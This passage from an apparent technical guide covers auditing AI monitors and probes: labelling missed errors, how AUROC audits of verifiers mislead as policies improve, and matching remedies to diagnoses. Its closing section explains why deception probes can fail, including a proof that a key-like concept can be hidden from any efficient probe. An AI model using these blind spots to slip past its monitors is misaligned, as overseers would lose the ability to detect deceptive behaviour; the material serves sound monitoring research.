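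The team can find out what an error depends on by training one auditor on the component's own input and another on that input plus additional context. If only the second succeeds, the component needs more input. For monitors that write out their reasoning, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines groups by questions about that reasoning, such as whether it distinguishes the user's request from the response under review.

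### 7. Label a random sample of unflagged cases

To avoid verification bias, the team also needs labels for a random sample of unflagged traffic.

The score and cause of each missed error are more informative than the total number of misses. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proposes studying misses this way for a monitor of reasoning errors that transferred poorly to a new dataset. Reviewers would assign the missed errors to categories fixed in advance, such as a wrong initial strategy or a repeated loop. This would show whether a high threshold was suppressing useful alarms or whether most of the errors were of a kind the monitor wasn't designed to detect.

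Suppose the team in the example finds 20 misses. The probe with products flags 12 of them, 5 depend on a log file that the model never read, and 3 scored just below the threshold. Most of the misses then suggest that the original probe's class is too simple, but no probe on the model's activations could catch the 5 that depend on the log. Twenty cases are too few to estimate precisely how common each cause is, but they are enough to show that no single repair would fix all the misses.

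### How an audit can mislead

Some audits make a good component look worse as the policy improves. Suppose a maths answer succeeds only if it is in the required format (F) and is also correct (M). A format checker should detect only failures of F. But a team may measure its AUROC against overall success, using the policy's latest answers. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show that this score is a mixture:

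AUROC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

Here q is the share of failed answers that satisfy F. A_own is the checker's AUROC on its intended task, separating successes from answers that fail F. A_cross is its AUROC at separating successes from answers that satisfy F and fail only M.

A perfect format checker gives the same score to every answer in the right format, so its A_own is 1 and its A_cross is 0.5. Its overall score is then 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that are in the right format. If q is a third, the score is 0.833. If q is 97%, the score is 0.515, which is almost the same as guessing, even though the checker still identifies every format error correctly.

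This happened on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training raised the share of answers in the right format from 42% to 98%, and a learned format checker's score fell from 0.919 to 0.506. Its A_own hardly changed, from 0.997 to 0.995.

Such a score can also rank components in the wrong order. In an engine-design task where q was 0.97, a learned checker with an A_own of 0.966 scored 0.532 overall, higher than the perfect checker's 0.515, because it had picked up a little information about M. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that the best predictor of overall success always scores at least as high as a perfect checker of F. A team that used this score to evaluate richer classes could therefore see gains unrelated to F and conclude that the original class was too small.

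Retraining in response to the score made the checkers worse in a task about analysing heart recordings on a small device. Here F was whether a program stayed within limits on time, processor cycles and memory. Cieślak and Łubiński simulated a rule that retrains a checker on the policy's recent outputs, labelled by overall success, whenever its score falls by at least 0.05. The rule triggered in all four settings. The checkers' average AUROC for F on outputs from the original policy fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.719, and the share of selected programs that broke a limit rose from 14.8% to 17.9%.

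Even with the correct labels for F, the AUROC fell to 0.765 in one setting, because the improved policy's outputs contained too few examples of breaking the limits. Adding an equal number of outputs from the original policy kept the AUROC at 1.000 in every setting.

The best protection is to label F directly and test the checker on its own kind of failure, but this requires more examples as q rises. By the paper's bound, estimating A_own to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 randomly chosen failures when q is 0.5 and 58,000 when it is 0.97. An easier method is to build two test sets with different, known values of q from stored examples. If the score is 0.9 at q = 0.2 and 0.6 at q = 0.8, solving the two equations gives A_own = 1 and A_cross = 0.5.

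The retraining experiment used small classifiers and one benchmark, so the damage may be larger or smaller in large reward models. The formula holds for any component that a team scores this way.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

| Result of the checks | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error levels off too high, and a richer class does better on new sources as well | Class too small | Richer class |
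| Error is still falling, and is much lower on the training data | Too few examples | More data |
| Every class levels off at the same error, and an auditor with more context does better | Missing evidence | More input |
| Error rises on new inputs, and the same class works when trained on old and new inputs together | Distribution shift | Refitting on both |
| A richer class does better but costs too much to run on everything | Class too small for the budget | Second stage for suspicious cases |

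In the example, the probe with products is the obvious first choice because it removes 8.5 of the 14.5 points of avoidable error and takes little more compute to run. The fine-tuned model would remove another 3 points, which might justify using it as a second stage.

More input may not help unless the component also has a way to use it. Xu tested this by rerunning a request with the other customers' data changed, then giving monitors the result and a rule for comparing the two answers. Their balanced accuracy was 90.0%, but it was 50.4% when they had the rule and had to imagine the second run. When they had the correct stored value, it was 68.2% without the rule and 100% with it.

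### When training can't find the right function

This procedure can miss a capacity problem, because a richer class may contain the right function even when training fails to find it. The team would then see no gain and wrongly conclude that capacity wasn't the problem. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient probe can do meaningfully better than chance on a concept whose pattern is as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function. Anyone who has the secret key can compute such a function quickly, so a network of moderate size could represent it exactly, with the key built into its weights, even though no efficient method could learn it from examples.

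So a flat result in step 3 is evidence about the class, the training method and the data together. To help separate them, the team can train the richer class on a planted concept, which is a made-up label with a similar structure to the real one, such as the product of two features that linear probes can already read. The team uses the same activations and number of examples as before. If training doesn't find the planted concept, its failure on the real one is very weak evidence about the class.

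In that case, an even larger class is unlikely to solve the problem. It may help more to train separate probes for the parts of the concept, such as belief and assertion, and then learn how to combine their scores. Lee and Kondor got their best results on grammatical agreement this way. But someone has to guess what the parts are and label them, and for a concept like deception the guess could easily be wrong.
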